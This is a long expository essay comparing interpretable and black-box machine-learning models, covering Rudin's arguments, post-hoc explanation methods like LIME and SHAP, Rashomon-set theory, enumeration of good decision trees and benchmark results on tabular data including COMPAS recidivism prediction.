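Some researchers think counterfactual explanations give people what they need while the model stays secret. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would alter the model's decision may not be the easiest for the person to make. One applicant might qualify for a loan by reducing debt by $5,000 and increasing savings by 50 per cent, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender does not know which is easier for the applicant, who may discover only later that they cannot find such a job.

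A lender could respond by offering several changes, or software that lets applicants try out their own. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend moving towards interactive methods that help people question and contest a decision. Applicants would be equally uncertain if a lender used a three-rule model but disclosed only one counterfactual, so the difficulty does not come from the model's complexity. If applicants had the rules, they could check any plan.

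Rudin suggests another way to give a short answer, which is to use a rule set that refuses a loan if any one of its rules applies. One rule might cover applicants with at least four bad past trades, and another those with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the set contains hundreds of rules, the lender only has to show the applicant one that applied, because that rule is a sufficient reason for the refusal. It may not be sufficient advice, since an applicant who fixes that problem could still be refused under another rule.

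### Trade secrets and gaming

A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income to a free model with three rules. Rudin regards this as a major obstacle to adopting simple models, one that only policy can remove. The company earns money from its predictions but loses little when a mistake keeps somebody in prison. A company that keeps its model secret also has a reason to make it complex, because competitors could easily work out a simple one.

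Rudin illustrates the danger with BreezoMeter, a proprietary air-quality model that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin expects the public will never learn why, and notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer.

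Rudin discusses two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Developers could receive a single payment for a model that then becomes public. Rudin concedes that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from taking part where machine learning would benefit society.

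Supporters of secrecy also argue that people would game a public model. Rudin replies that a model that people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measured creditworthiness properly, people could raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy.

Credit scores show how hard this is to achieve. Lipton reports that FICO uses logistic regression for its credit models, partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as much as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores. The objection is weaker for the recidivism model, because age and number of past offences are harder to change at will. Complex models can also be manipulated. Lipton mentions image networks that make mistakes after changes to a picture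 too small for a person to notice.

### Checking explanations against a known answer

For most black boxes, nobody knows the correct explanation, so it is hard to measure how accurate LIME or SHAP is. Bin Tareaf and colleagues avoided this problem by applying both methods to their additive model, whose feature importances they could calculate exactly. They compared the feature rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts τ into the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

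| Method | Model it explained | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | additive model | 0.626 | 81% |
| SHAP, estimated from 25 samples | additive model | 0.724 | 86% |
| SHAP, estimated from 500 samples | additive model | 0.870 | 94% |
| SHAP for trees, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |

SHAP improved with more computation, but LIME did not. About six of LIME's ten strongest features were among the true top ten. The result for XGBoost is less informative, because the researchers compared it with the additive model's feature importances, and the two models may use features differently.

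Some of LIME's disagreement may also arise because an average of its weights for individual cases need not measure the same thing as a feature's importance in the whole model. The comparison provides little evidence of how well LIME explained any one person's result. Still, an auditor who wanted to know what the additive model relied on would have got a partly wrong answer from LIME, but could have read the right one from the model itself.

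Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reached a conclusion more favourable to black boxes. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to make predictions from it. For each explanation method, they drew one curve per feature. With SHAP, the curve shows the feature's average contribution to the prediction at each value. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers, fitting only a constant. They tested this on 13 datasets with four types of black box. The AUCs below are averages over the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

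| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer say these results do not settle Rudin's claim but "lean the other way". A developer who keeps the black box gets the best accuracy, and the SHAP curves show almost as much about the outcome as the additive model would.

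The weakness in this argument is that the curves are incomplete. In the same study, they reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. Much of the rest comes from features that act in combination, which separate curves cannot show. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's advantage over the additive model to the same combinations, so the curves leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. They would mislead a patient whose prediction depended on such a combination. The additive model's curves describe its predictions completely, but its AUC is 0.017 lower. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure does not cover whether people can audit or contest a decision, and that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and be useless in practice.

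The study does refute an extreme version of the case against explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the critics as saying that any match between an explanation and a black box's reasoning is due to chance. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, the fit to the black box's predictions fell from 0.80 to −0.42, where a score of zero is no better than always predicting the average. Real SHAP curves therefore contain a lot of information about the outputs, though the test cannot show whether the black box produces those outputs in the way the curves suggest.

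### Disagreement and manipulation

Different post-hoc methods often attribute the same prediction to different features. Selbæk and Hammer say there is still no settled way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and their experiments suggest that some popular quality measures make the problem worse. They deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether five measures scored the intact versions higher. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A third usually scored explanations with shuffled values higher. The other two scored the intact explanation higher in over 95 per cent of comparisons, so developers can test explanations if they choose the right measures.

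Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several types of model on each of five datasets, including COMPAS data, and compared the SHAP explanations of those that predicted best. The explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases, but became more alike as the amount of data increased. This variation doesn't necessarily mean that the SHAP explanations were wrong, since models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. But a researcher who explains only one model and reports "the" important features may be listing features that this model only happened to rely on because of how it was trained.

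A dishonest developer could also manipulate the explanations. LIME and SHAP run a black box on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. A developer could build a model that recognises these artificial inputs and gives harmless answers to them, while using race in real cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites research on such attacks against LIME and SHAP, and on the manipulation of counterfactual explanations. This research shows that manipulation is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. Manipulation matters most where the company that owns the model also produces the explanations and nobody else can examine either.

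The law may not prevent this. Rudin observed that the European Union's data protection rules call for an explanation of some automated decisions, but that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Lipton argued that a useful explanation must make claims that someone could prove false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if someone does.

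### How people explain their own decisions

Judges, doctors and loan officers cannot show anyone how they reach a decision. Lipton points out that people can explain their decisions only afterwards, and that these explanations may have little to do with how they decided. The explanations can still be useful. When a student asks where to submit a paper, an adviser who gives reasons for choosing a conference is more helpful than one who only names it, even if the reasons came to mind after the choice. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) quotes a similar view, that people accept each other's rationalisations as some insight into what they think. But it notes that this seems very different from the understanding an interpretable model provides.

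The comparison makes it hard to reject all post-hoc explanations on principle, but it does little to recommend them. Lipton recalls that universities have justified admissions decisions by citing virtues such as "leadership" and "originality", explanations that often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and warns against reproducing this on a large scale with machines. A court can also choose a three-rule model over COMPAS, whereas it cannot choose how judges' minds work.

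Publishing a model would solve the problems caused by its secrecy, but not those caused by its complexity. If the company published COMPAS, judges could see that it ignores the seriousness of the crime, defendants could recalculate their scores after correcting a mistake, and journalists would not have to infer the role of race from a linear approximation. Publishing a large neural network would reveal its inputs and let outsiders run tests, but they would still need a separate method to describe how it combines the inputs. Surrogates could still agree with the network for the wrong reasons, and maps and curves would still leave out how features work together.

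## Why a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one

Rudin argues that for many tabular datasets, some simple model is about as accurate as a black box, and developers only have to find it. A court or hospital would then not have to accept a model people can't read in order to make fewer mistakes. Rudin starts by observing that a dataset often has many models that are about equally good.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven types of model to predict loan defaults from FICO credit records. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7 per cent for a random forest to 73.8 per cent for a two-layer additive model, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent. The models relied on different features. Scrambling the values of an external risk estimate raised the error measure by 18 per cent for the boosted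 trees but only 2 per cent for the logistic regression. Scrambling a measure of revolving credit use raised it by 3 per cent for the boosted trees and 23 per cent for the logistic regression.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. He used it to criticise statisticians who fitted one model and drew conclusions about how nature works, since another model might fit equally well but lead to different conclusions. But he also believed that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

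Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a model class *F* as

*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*<sub>best</sub>) + θ }.

Here *L* is the training error, *f*<sub>best</sub> is the model in *F* with the lowest training error, and θ is a small margin. If the best tree misclassifies 30 per cent of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of *F*, which for a finite class is the share of models that are nearly as good as the best one.

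### Simple models drawn at random

Suppose 1 per cent of the models in a large class are good in this sense, and 500 are simple. If the simple ones are a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one is good is about 99.3 per cent.

Semenova and colleagues prove a version of this that applies to error on the whole population and allows for an unlucky training sample. For a class of 100,000 models, a 99 per cent guarantee requires 526 simple models if the ratio is 1 per cent, and 5,156 if it is 0.1 per cent.

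The researchers call the random sample artificial, since nobody chooses simple models that way. Short rule lists might all lie in a part of the class where no model predicts well. The ratio of 1 per cent is also far above their estimates for decision trees of depth seven on 38 datasets. With a margin of five percentage points, even the "large" ratios were only around 10<sup>−37</sup> per cent. At that ratio, 500 random draws would almost certainly find no good tree. There can still be a great many good trees, because the total number of trees is so vast, but random drawing does not explain why some of them are small.

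### Simple models close to complex ones

A second theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The errors of any two models must also differ by at most *K* times the distance between them, for some fixed number *K*. If *K* is 1 and δ is 0.01, some simple model has an error at most 0.01 higher than that of the best complex model.

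Packing balls of radius δ into the Rashomon set without overlap shows that there are several such models. Each ball contains a simple model, and no two balls share one, so a set with room for 40 balls contains at least 40 good simple models.

Both conditions matter. If the simple models are bunched together, none may be near a good complex model. If the error measure can jump between similar models, a simple model can be close to a good complex one and still do badly. A count of wrong answers can jump this way because a tiny change in a score may move it across the threshold and reverse the prediction.

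The argument depends mainly on the closeness condition, because if every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, however few good models there are. The size of the Rashomon set mainly affects how many simple models qualify. Rudin and colleagues (2024) consider the condition reasonable for trees, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well, especially if the deeper ones do not overfit. They also point out that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but that tree may be much too large to read.

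Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data, but they suggest an indirect sign. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five standard methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, had training results within about five percentage points of one another. If a developer runs several such methods and they perform similarly, a search for a good simple model is more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and a five-point difference might matter to a hospital.

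### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a four-step explanation for why many models are often about equally good. Noise here means randomness in the outcome. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they reoffend, perhaps because only one of them finds a job.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of cases. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance of its errors is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise then reverses a random 20 per cent of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26 per cent of cases and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

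Second, higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to test error. The researchers' limit on the gap between the two includes a term proportional to √(σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*), where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance and *n* is the number of training cases.

Third, a developer who tests models on held-out cases notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. The researchers simulated this on four real datasets. They added noise and chose the depth of a CART tree based on its accuracy on held-out cases. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

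Fourth, the simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, because each extra level of depth adds bad trees faster than good ones. The researchers examined 19 datasets, using trees and linear models, and the ratio fell as complexity increased on all of them. They also proved this for fully grown trees under certain conditions, including that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong. Since a larger share of the simpler class is good, an even simpler model may be good too.

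The fourth step compares the models in each class only with the best model in that class. The ratio can therefore be high even if the best two-level tree is mediocre, since many other two-level trees may be equally mediocre. The evidence that simple models can match complex ones comes from the third step, where the developer finds that the simpler class does at least as well on held-out cases. The simpler class may still be unreadable. For example, noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but a smaller ensemble can still be a black box.

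More data reduces the effect of the noise. With 100 times as many cases, √(σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*) falls to a tenth of its size, so the developer has less reason to simplify. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments.

### Breiman's dilemma

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this theory to argue that Breiman's two observations generally do not both hold for the same data. If many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple, so accuracy does not require complexity. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models of the time were linear models and greedy trees. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin objects that the B applies to CART and that a better search can find better trees.

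Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test cases. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin disagrees with Breiman's view that this was an exception and calls it the norm. A scorecard with 27 features is still much longer than the ones people can memorise.

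Boosting and other complex methods also did no better than logistic regression when Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and electrical records, some about equipment from the 1880s. Engineers could comment on the logistic regression, which helped the team correct the data.

According to Rudin, the argument holds only if the outcomes are noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon effect and the simple class of models can approximate the complex one. It does not extend to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where complex networks perform best.

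Noise is not enough without the second condition. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and a case is positive when an odd number of features are present. Random noise then reverses 10 per cent of the outcomes, so a model that has learned the rule is right 90 per cent of the time. In a decision tree, any leaf reached after fewer than ten tests is half positive, so the tree needs all 1,024 leaves to match that accuracy. A developer who tried small trees would find at the third step that they do no better than guessing. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence, so whether a simple model exists depends on which models count as simple.

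### What small trees can approximate

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when small trees can approximate a given yes-or-no function *c*, such as a trained neural network. The trees may use only tests from a fixed collection *H*, for example thresholds on single features. The researchers distinguish three properties:

- *c* is approximable if, for every distribution of cases and every error ε above zero, some finite tree disagrees with *c* on at most a share ε of cases.
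- *c* is interpretable if there is also a limit on the tree's depth that depends only on ε. The limit has to hold once ε is small enough, and how small may depend on the distribution.
- *c* is uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every distribution and every ε.

Their main theorem applies when *H* has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of points that the tests in *H* can divide in every possible way. Exactly one of these statements is then true:

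1. *c* is not approximable.
2. *c* is approximable but not interpretable.
3. *c* is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. For some number κ that depends only on *c* and *H*, trees of depth at most κ can achieve any error above zero on any distribution.

If the VC dimension is infinite, the depth in the third case grows at most logarithmically as ε shrinks. The researchers don't know whether a constant depth would be enough in that case too.

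A disk on a flat surface illustrates all three cases. If the tests compare only the horizontal coordinate, no tree can separate a point inside the disk from a point outside it with the same horizontal coordinate, so the disk is not approximable. If the tests can use any straight line, trees can approximate the disk, but they may need more and more lines when the data points crowd around its edge. If no data points fall in a narrow band around the edge, a polygon with a fixed number of sides separates the inside from the outside, and the tree's depth stays constant.

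The theorem rules out intermediate cases, such as a function whose trees must get slowly deeper as the required error falls. The proof has two cases. If trees of some fixed depth *d* can beat guessing by a fixed margin on every distribution, a majority vote among a fixed number *r* of them gives the right answers, and stacking these trees produces a single tree of depth at most *rd*. If not, ever harder distributions can be combined into one for which no limit on depth is enough.

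Under this theorem, a rule can be "interpretable" even if its tree is too large to read. The odd-number rule falls under the third case, with a depth of ten, but its tree has 1,024 leaves. The tree may also have to change with the distribution and the required error. Bressan and colleagues do not study how to find the trees or how much data this takes, and they approximate a fixed function instead of a noisy outcome. Their theorem shows when a limit on depth exists, but a developer still needs data to find out whether a tree of readable size is accurate.

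A small tree that is accurate for only some cases can pass the rest to a black box. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026), each leaf either makes a prediction or defers to the black box, with a penalty for every deferred case. Suppose a leaf covers 100 training cases, of which the tree gets 30 wrong and the black box 10. With a penalty of 0.1 per case, deferring gives 10 errors plus a penalty of 10, for a total of 20. This is less than the tree's 30 errors, so the leaf defers. People can follow the tree's own predictions and see why it deferred, but they cannot follow the black box's predictions.

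### Good models that disagree about one person

A court that looks for an accurate simple model may find thousands, and these models can disagree about the same defendant. Two of the CORELS lists disagreed about a 24-year-old with two prior offences.

The noise that helps simple models compete also leaves more room for such disagreement. Semenova and colleagues (2023) measure it by pattern diversity. They record each good model's predictions for all training cases, remove duplicate patterns, and calculate the average share of cases on which two patterns differ. If *L* is the best model's error and *e* = *L* + θ, the diversity is at most

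2*e*(1 − *e*) + 2θ.

With θ = 0.01, the upper limit on disagreement is about 8 per cent when the best model misclassifies about 2 per cent of cases, and about 47 per cent when it misclassifies about 33 per cent. Actual disagreement can be much lower. Adding noise to 12 datasets increased the number of good trees on average, and increased their diversity for most datasets.

The rate of disagreement varies widely around the average from person to person. If 95 per cent of the patterns give a defendant the same prediction, two patterns drawn at random will give that person different predictions 9.5 per cent of the time. If the patterns are evenly split, two will differ half the time, and the prediction depends on which model the developer happened to choose.

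Choosing a black box doesn't prevent equally accurate models from disagreeing about the same person. If a larger class of models includes all the small trees, the models in it that meet the same limit on error disagree about at least as many people. A judge who cites a prediction as a reason for detention should therefore know whether an equally accurate model would have predicted the opposite.

### Listing the good trees

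*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every tree in such a set. It scores trees as GOSDT does and keeps every tree scoring at most (1 + ε) times the best score. If the best score is 0.350 and ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.357.

TreeFARMS first uses GOSDT to find the best score and then searches again with a limit set above that score. In the second search, it discards an unfinished tree only if its score would exceed the limit even with the best possible predictions in the unfinished parts. Many trees share the same subtrees and scores, so the program stores them in groups. Even so, the list can be too long to store. For the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a limit 15 per cent above the best score, there are about 10<sup>12</sup> trees, so the program has to sample them at random.

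Later algorithms are faster. The one in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order from the best, so a user can stop after any number. RESPLIT, by Babbar and colleagues, finds promising tops of trees with SPLIT and uses TreeFARMS to fill in the lower parts. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use a fast approximate method to estimate how good a tree could be after each test, and drop the test if the estimate exceeds the limit. They compared run times for trees of depth five, allowing 90 hours and 200 GB of memory:

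| Data | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Credit | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 39 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Customer loss | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 43 minutes | 35 seconds |

Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the limit, but it can miss some trees that qualify. On each dataset where Heile and colleagues could compare its results with a complete list, it found at least 98 per cent of the qualifying trees on average.

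A developer with a list of good trees can apply requirements that were not part of the original search. A program can check whether each tree has similar error rates for men and women, or whether its predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises. An interactive tool called TimberTrek displays 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data for users to compare. A developer could also abuse this freedom by looking for an accurate tree that favours certain people. Publishing the selection criteria before the search would make this harder.

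The same list can show how much the trees' predictions differ for a defendant. If 1,300 of the 1,365 trees predict arrest, the choice of tree matters little for this person. If only 700 do, the court could treat the prediction as undecided and rely on other evidence.

Such a count depends on λ, ε, the maximum depth and the available thresholds. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduces an algorithm that lists good trees without first reducing continuous features to a few yes-or-no conditions. In its experiments, searches limited to coarse conditions missed many good trees, some important features, and some of the disagreement between models. The good trees may therefore all agree about a defendant when age has only three bands, but disagree when the algorithm can split at any age.

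## How much accuracy simple models give up in practice

Theory can show when an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but not how accurate it will be on a particular dataset. To find out, a developer has to fit a simple and a complex model to the same data and compare their test errors. Many published comparisons favour one side. The best-known picture of the trade-off isn't based on a comparison.

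### A chart without data

When DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, it included a chart showing models becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. A researcher could produce a similar curve by comparing CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018, or by deleting parts of a complex model until it became inaccurate. Neither experiment would show how accurate a well-made simple model can be.

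In a fair comparison, researchers fit the simple model as carefully as its rival. Rudin observes that tuning an algorithm (choosing settings such as the number of trees) often changes accuracy more than switching to another algorithm. Reviewers tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method well and its competitors badly. Both models should have the same features, or the comparison will partly measure the value of the extra features. The comparison should also use held-out cases and state how large the simple model was allowed to be, since a decision tree can have four leaves or four thousand.

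*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model lowers the error from the 40 per cent expected by guessing to 20 per cent, a simple model with nine-tenths of that improvement has an error of 22 per cent. Two more errors per hundred cases might be acceptable in a shop but not in a hospital.

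### Interpretable models on 216 datasets

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven interpretable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and nine on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes. They did not test black boxes, so their results compare interpretable models only with one another.

The researchers limited the size of most models. Decision trees could have a depth of at most six. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that a boosting algorithm builds one feature at a time, could include at most two terms for pairs of features. Symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data, could produce equations with up to 70 elements, counting features, numbers and operations. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried up to 50 combinations of settings and tested on a quarter of the data.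 They repeated this with four different splits of the data.

On the yes-or-no datasets, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind. The scores of the other methods, including logistic regression and both kinds of decision tree, overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

The models ranked in a clear order on the numerical datasets. The EBM had the best average rank, followed by symbolic regression, an additive neural network and a linear model with added powers and products of features. Decision trees and ordinary linear models were in the last group. Trees probably did poorly partly because a tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so it can predict at most 64 different numbers. This limit matters less when the answer is only yes or no.

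The EBM ranked higher than symbolic regression on average, but their scores were not significantly different. Symbolic regression fell behind on datasets with many cases. Tripling its time limit on ten large datasets made almost no difference, and Billa and colleagues think its bias toward short equations kept it from using the finer patterns in the data.

For numerical outcomes, three properties of a dataset largely determined how well interpretable models did:

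- how closely the best single feature follows the outcome;
- how far the data depart from a linear relationship;
- how much the outcome differs between cases with similar features.

If one feature follows the outcome closely, all the methods perform similarly and a developer can choose the easiest to read. If the relationship between the features and the outcome is far from linear, linear models perform worse than the others. Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict how hard a dataset would be from dataset properties like these, and it explained 64 per cent of the variation in average scores. For yes-or-no outcomes it explained only 28 per cent, and it could rarely predict which of two methods would do better. A developer with a yes-or-no problem therefore has to try several methods.

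The models' ranking also changed when the test cases differed from the training cases. In one experiment, the researchers excluded a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. Decision trees fell in the ranking, probably partly because a tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so it cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data.

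GOSDT, the algorithm for optimal trees, produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees than the ordinary greedy algorithm. This is consistent with the earlier finding that optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones of similar size. Billa and colleagues set the penalty per leaf to at least 0.01, and a lower penalty might have made GOSDT's trees larger and more accurate.

### Additive models against black boxes

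People can read the graphs of an additive model but can seldom simulate the model by hand. Supporters often describe additive models as being as accurate as black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes, and that an additive model won one of the prizes.

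*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a comparison of test AUCs from the documentation of the software that implements the EBM.

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit-card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

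The EBM equals or beats both black boxes on all three datasets. But three datasets is a small sample, and when Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM on the heart data themselves, its AUC was 0.887, lower than the logistic regression's AUC in the table.

TabArena is a much larger benchmark, with 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists its results for 99 entries as of late October 2026. Tuning strongly affects these results. In classification, the EBM has a slightly higher rating than XGBoost when both use default settings, but XGBoost is ahead when both are tuned. A developer who compared a tuned EBM with an untuned XGBoost could conclude that transparency doesn't reduce accuracy.

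The strongest entries are now tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. To use one on a new dataset, a person gives it the training cases with their outcomes and the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, too many for anyone to work through a prediction by hand.

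The ratings below use the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. "Avoidable error" is the share of a model's error that the best model for each dataset avoids, averaged across datasets. The figures for boosted trees come from an average of several tuned models, while those for the two interpretable methods come from a single tuned model, because that is what a person would read.

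| Model | Classification: rating | Classification: avoidable error | Regression: rating | Regression: avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best foundation model | 1,929 | 4% | 2,395 | 1% |
| Best boosted trees | 1,416 | 19% | 1,521 | 10% |
| EBM | 1,268 | 23% | 1,105 | 17% |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 33% | 397 | 39% |

Going by their ratings, the best boosted trees would beat the EBM on about 70 per cent of classification datasets, and the best foundation model would beat it on about 98 per cent. The ratings measure how often one model beats another, but not by how much. Judging very roughly from the avoidable errors, boosted trees have about 4 per cent less error than the EBM, and the best foundation model has about 19 per cent less. If we take one minus the AUC as the error and the EBM has an AUC of 0.850, boosted trees would have about 0.856 and the foundation model about 0.879. In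 regression, the error is about 8 per cent lower for boosted trees and 16 per cent lower for the foundation model.

Additive models are therefore still close to boosted trees in classification, but no longer close to the best black boxes. Most of this change is recent. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025) rated the best boosted trees 37 points below the leading model, a tuned neural network. By late 2026, the best boosted trees were nearly 550 points behind the leader across all the datasets.

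The foundation models' lead is less certain on data that resemble everyday use. BeyondArena, a second benchmark, includes tests on periods later than the training data and on groups missing from it, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks still did best on these tests and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. In Cheng and colleagues' BeyondArena results, the best foundation model leads the best boosted trees by 236 points in classification, compared with 513 on TabArena. BeyondArena includes linear models but not the EBM.

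A developer can also make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer with a weighted average of the training outcomes, so a user can see how much each past case counted towards a prediction. The model did about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. But the earlier layers, which determine the weights, are still a black box, so the user can't see why the model treats two cases as similar.

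### Models small enough to simulate

TabArena does not include rule lists, point scores or single small trees, so its results do not show how much accuracy these models lose. Smaller studies give some idea. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO credit data was about two percentage points behind the best model, and the average AUC of Jung and colleagues' five-feature point scores was 0.05 lower than that of a random forest.

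Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, compared optimal trees with more complex models under a limit on how differently each model could treat groups such as men and women. At the same limit, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on test cases. But the tree algorithm consistently found models that treated the groups almost equally, which the other methods rarely did. An organisation that insists on nearly equal treatment may therefore have to rule out the more accurate black boxes.

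None of these studies included the foundation models of 2026, so the gap between a small tree and the best black box has probably grown. The gap also differs between datasets, and in some, such as the bail data, there is almost none. A court or hospital therefore needs the figure for its own data.

### COMPAS and the three rules

Recidivism prediction is the best-known case in which a simple model matches a complicated one. On the Broward County records, the CORELS rule lists predicted 66.5 per cent of test cases correctly and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, and Rudin adds that they make similar proportions of each kind of mistake. COMPAS uses about 130 factors and requires a software licence, while the three-rule CORELS model is free.

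For a court in Broward County, this is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. CORELS also had the advantage of fitting its rules to records from the same county where the researchers tested them. Rudin cites more direct evidence from other studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted recidivism about equally well, for several definitions of recidivism and many types of crime.

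*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* reports that ProPublica's two-year file includes too many people who reoffended, and that the true rate is about 36 per cent instead of 45. If the two models stayed near 66 per cent accuracy on corrected data, they would do little better than predicting "no arrest" for everybody, which would be right about 64 per cent of the time. Their similar accuracy would then mainly show that recidivism is hard to predict from such records. The data also record new charges rather than new offences, so the outcome depends partly on whom the police arrest.

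### When a readable model improves the data

Benchmarks compare algorithms on fixed datasets, but a developer can often correct the data. Rudin argues that a simple model can therefore end up more accurate than a black box, because people who understand a model notice problems in the data behind it.

In the New York manhole project, the main example, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. The team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, finding mistaken assumptions about how the data had arisen, and reprocessing the records. Its most accurate models were sparse and used features developed through this work.

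Suppose, for example, that a model rates manholes with no recorded repairs as low risk. An engineer who sees this rule might know that one district lost its old repair tickets, so an empty record there is not evidence that a manhole is safe. The team could then correct the model by marking those records as missing and fitting it again.

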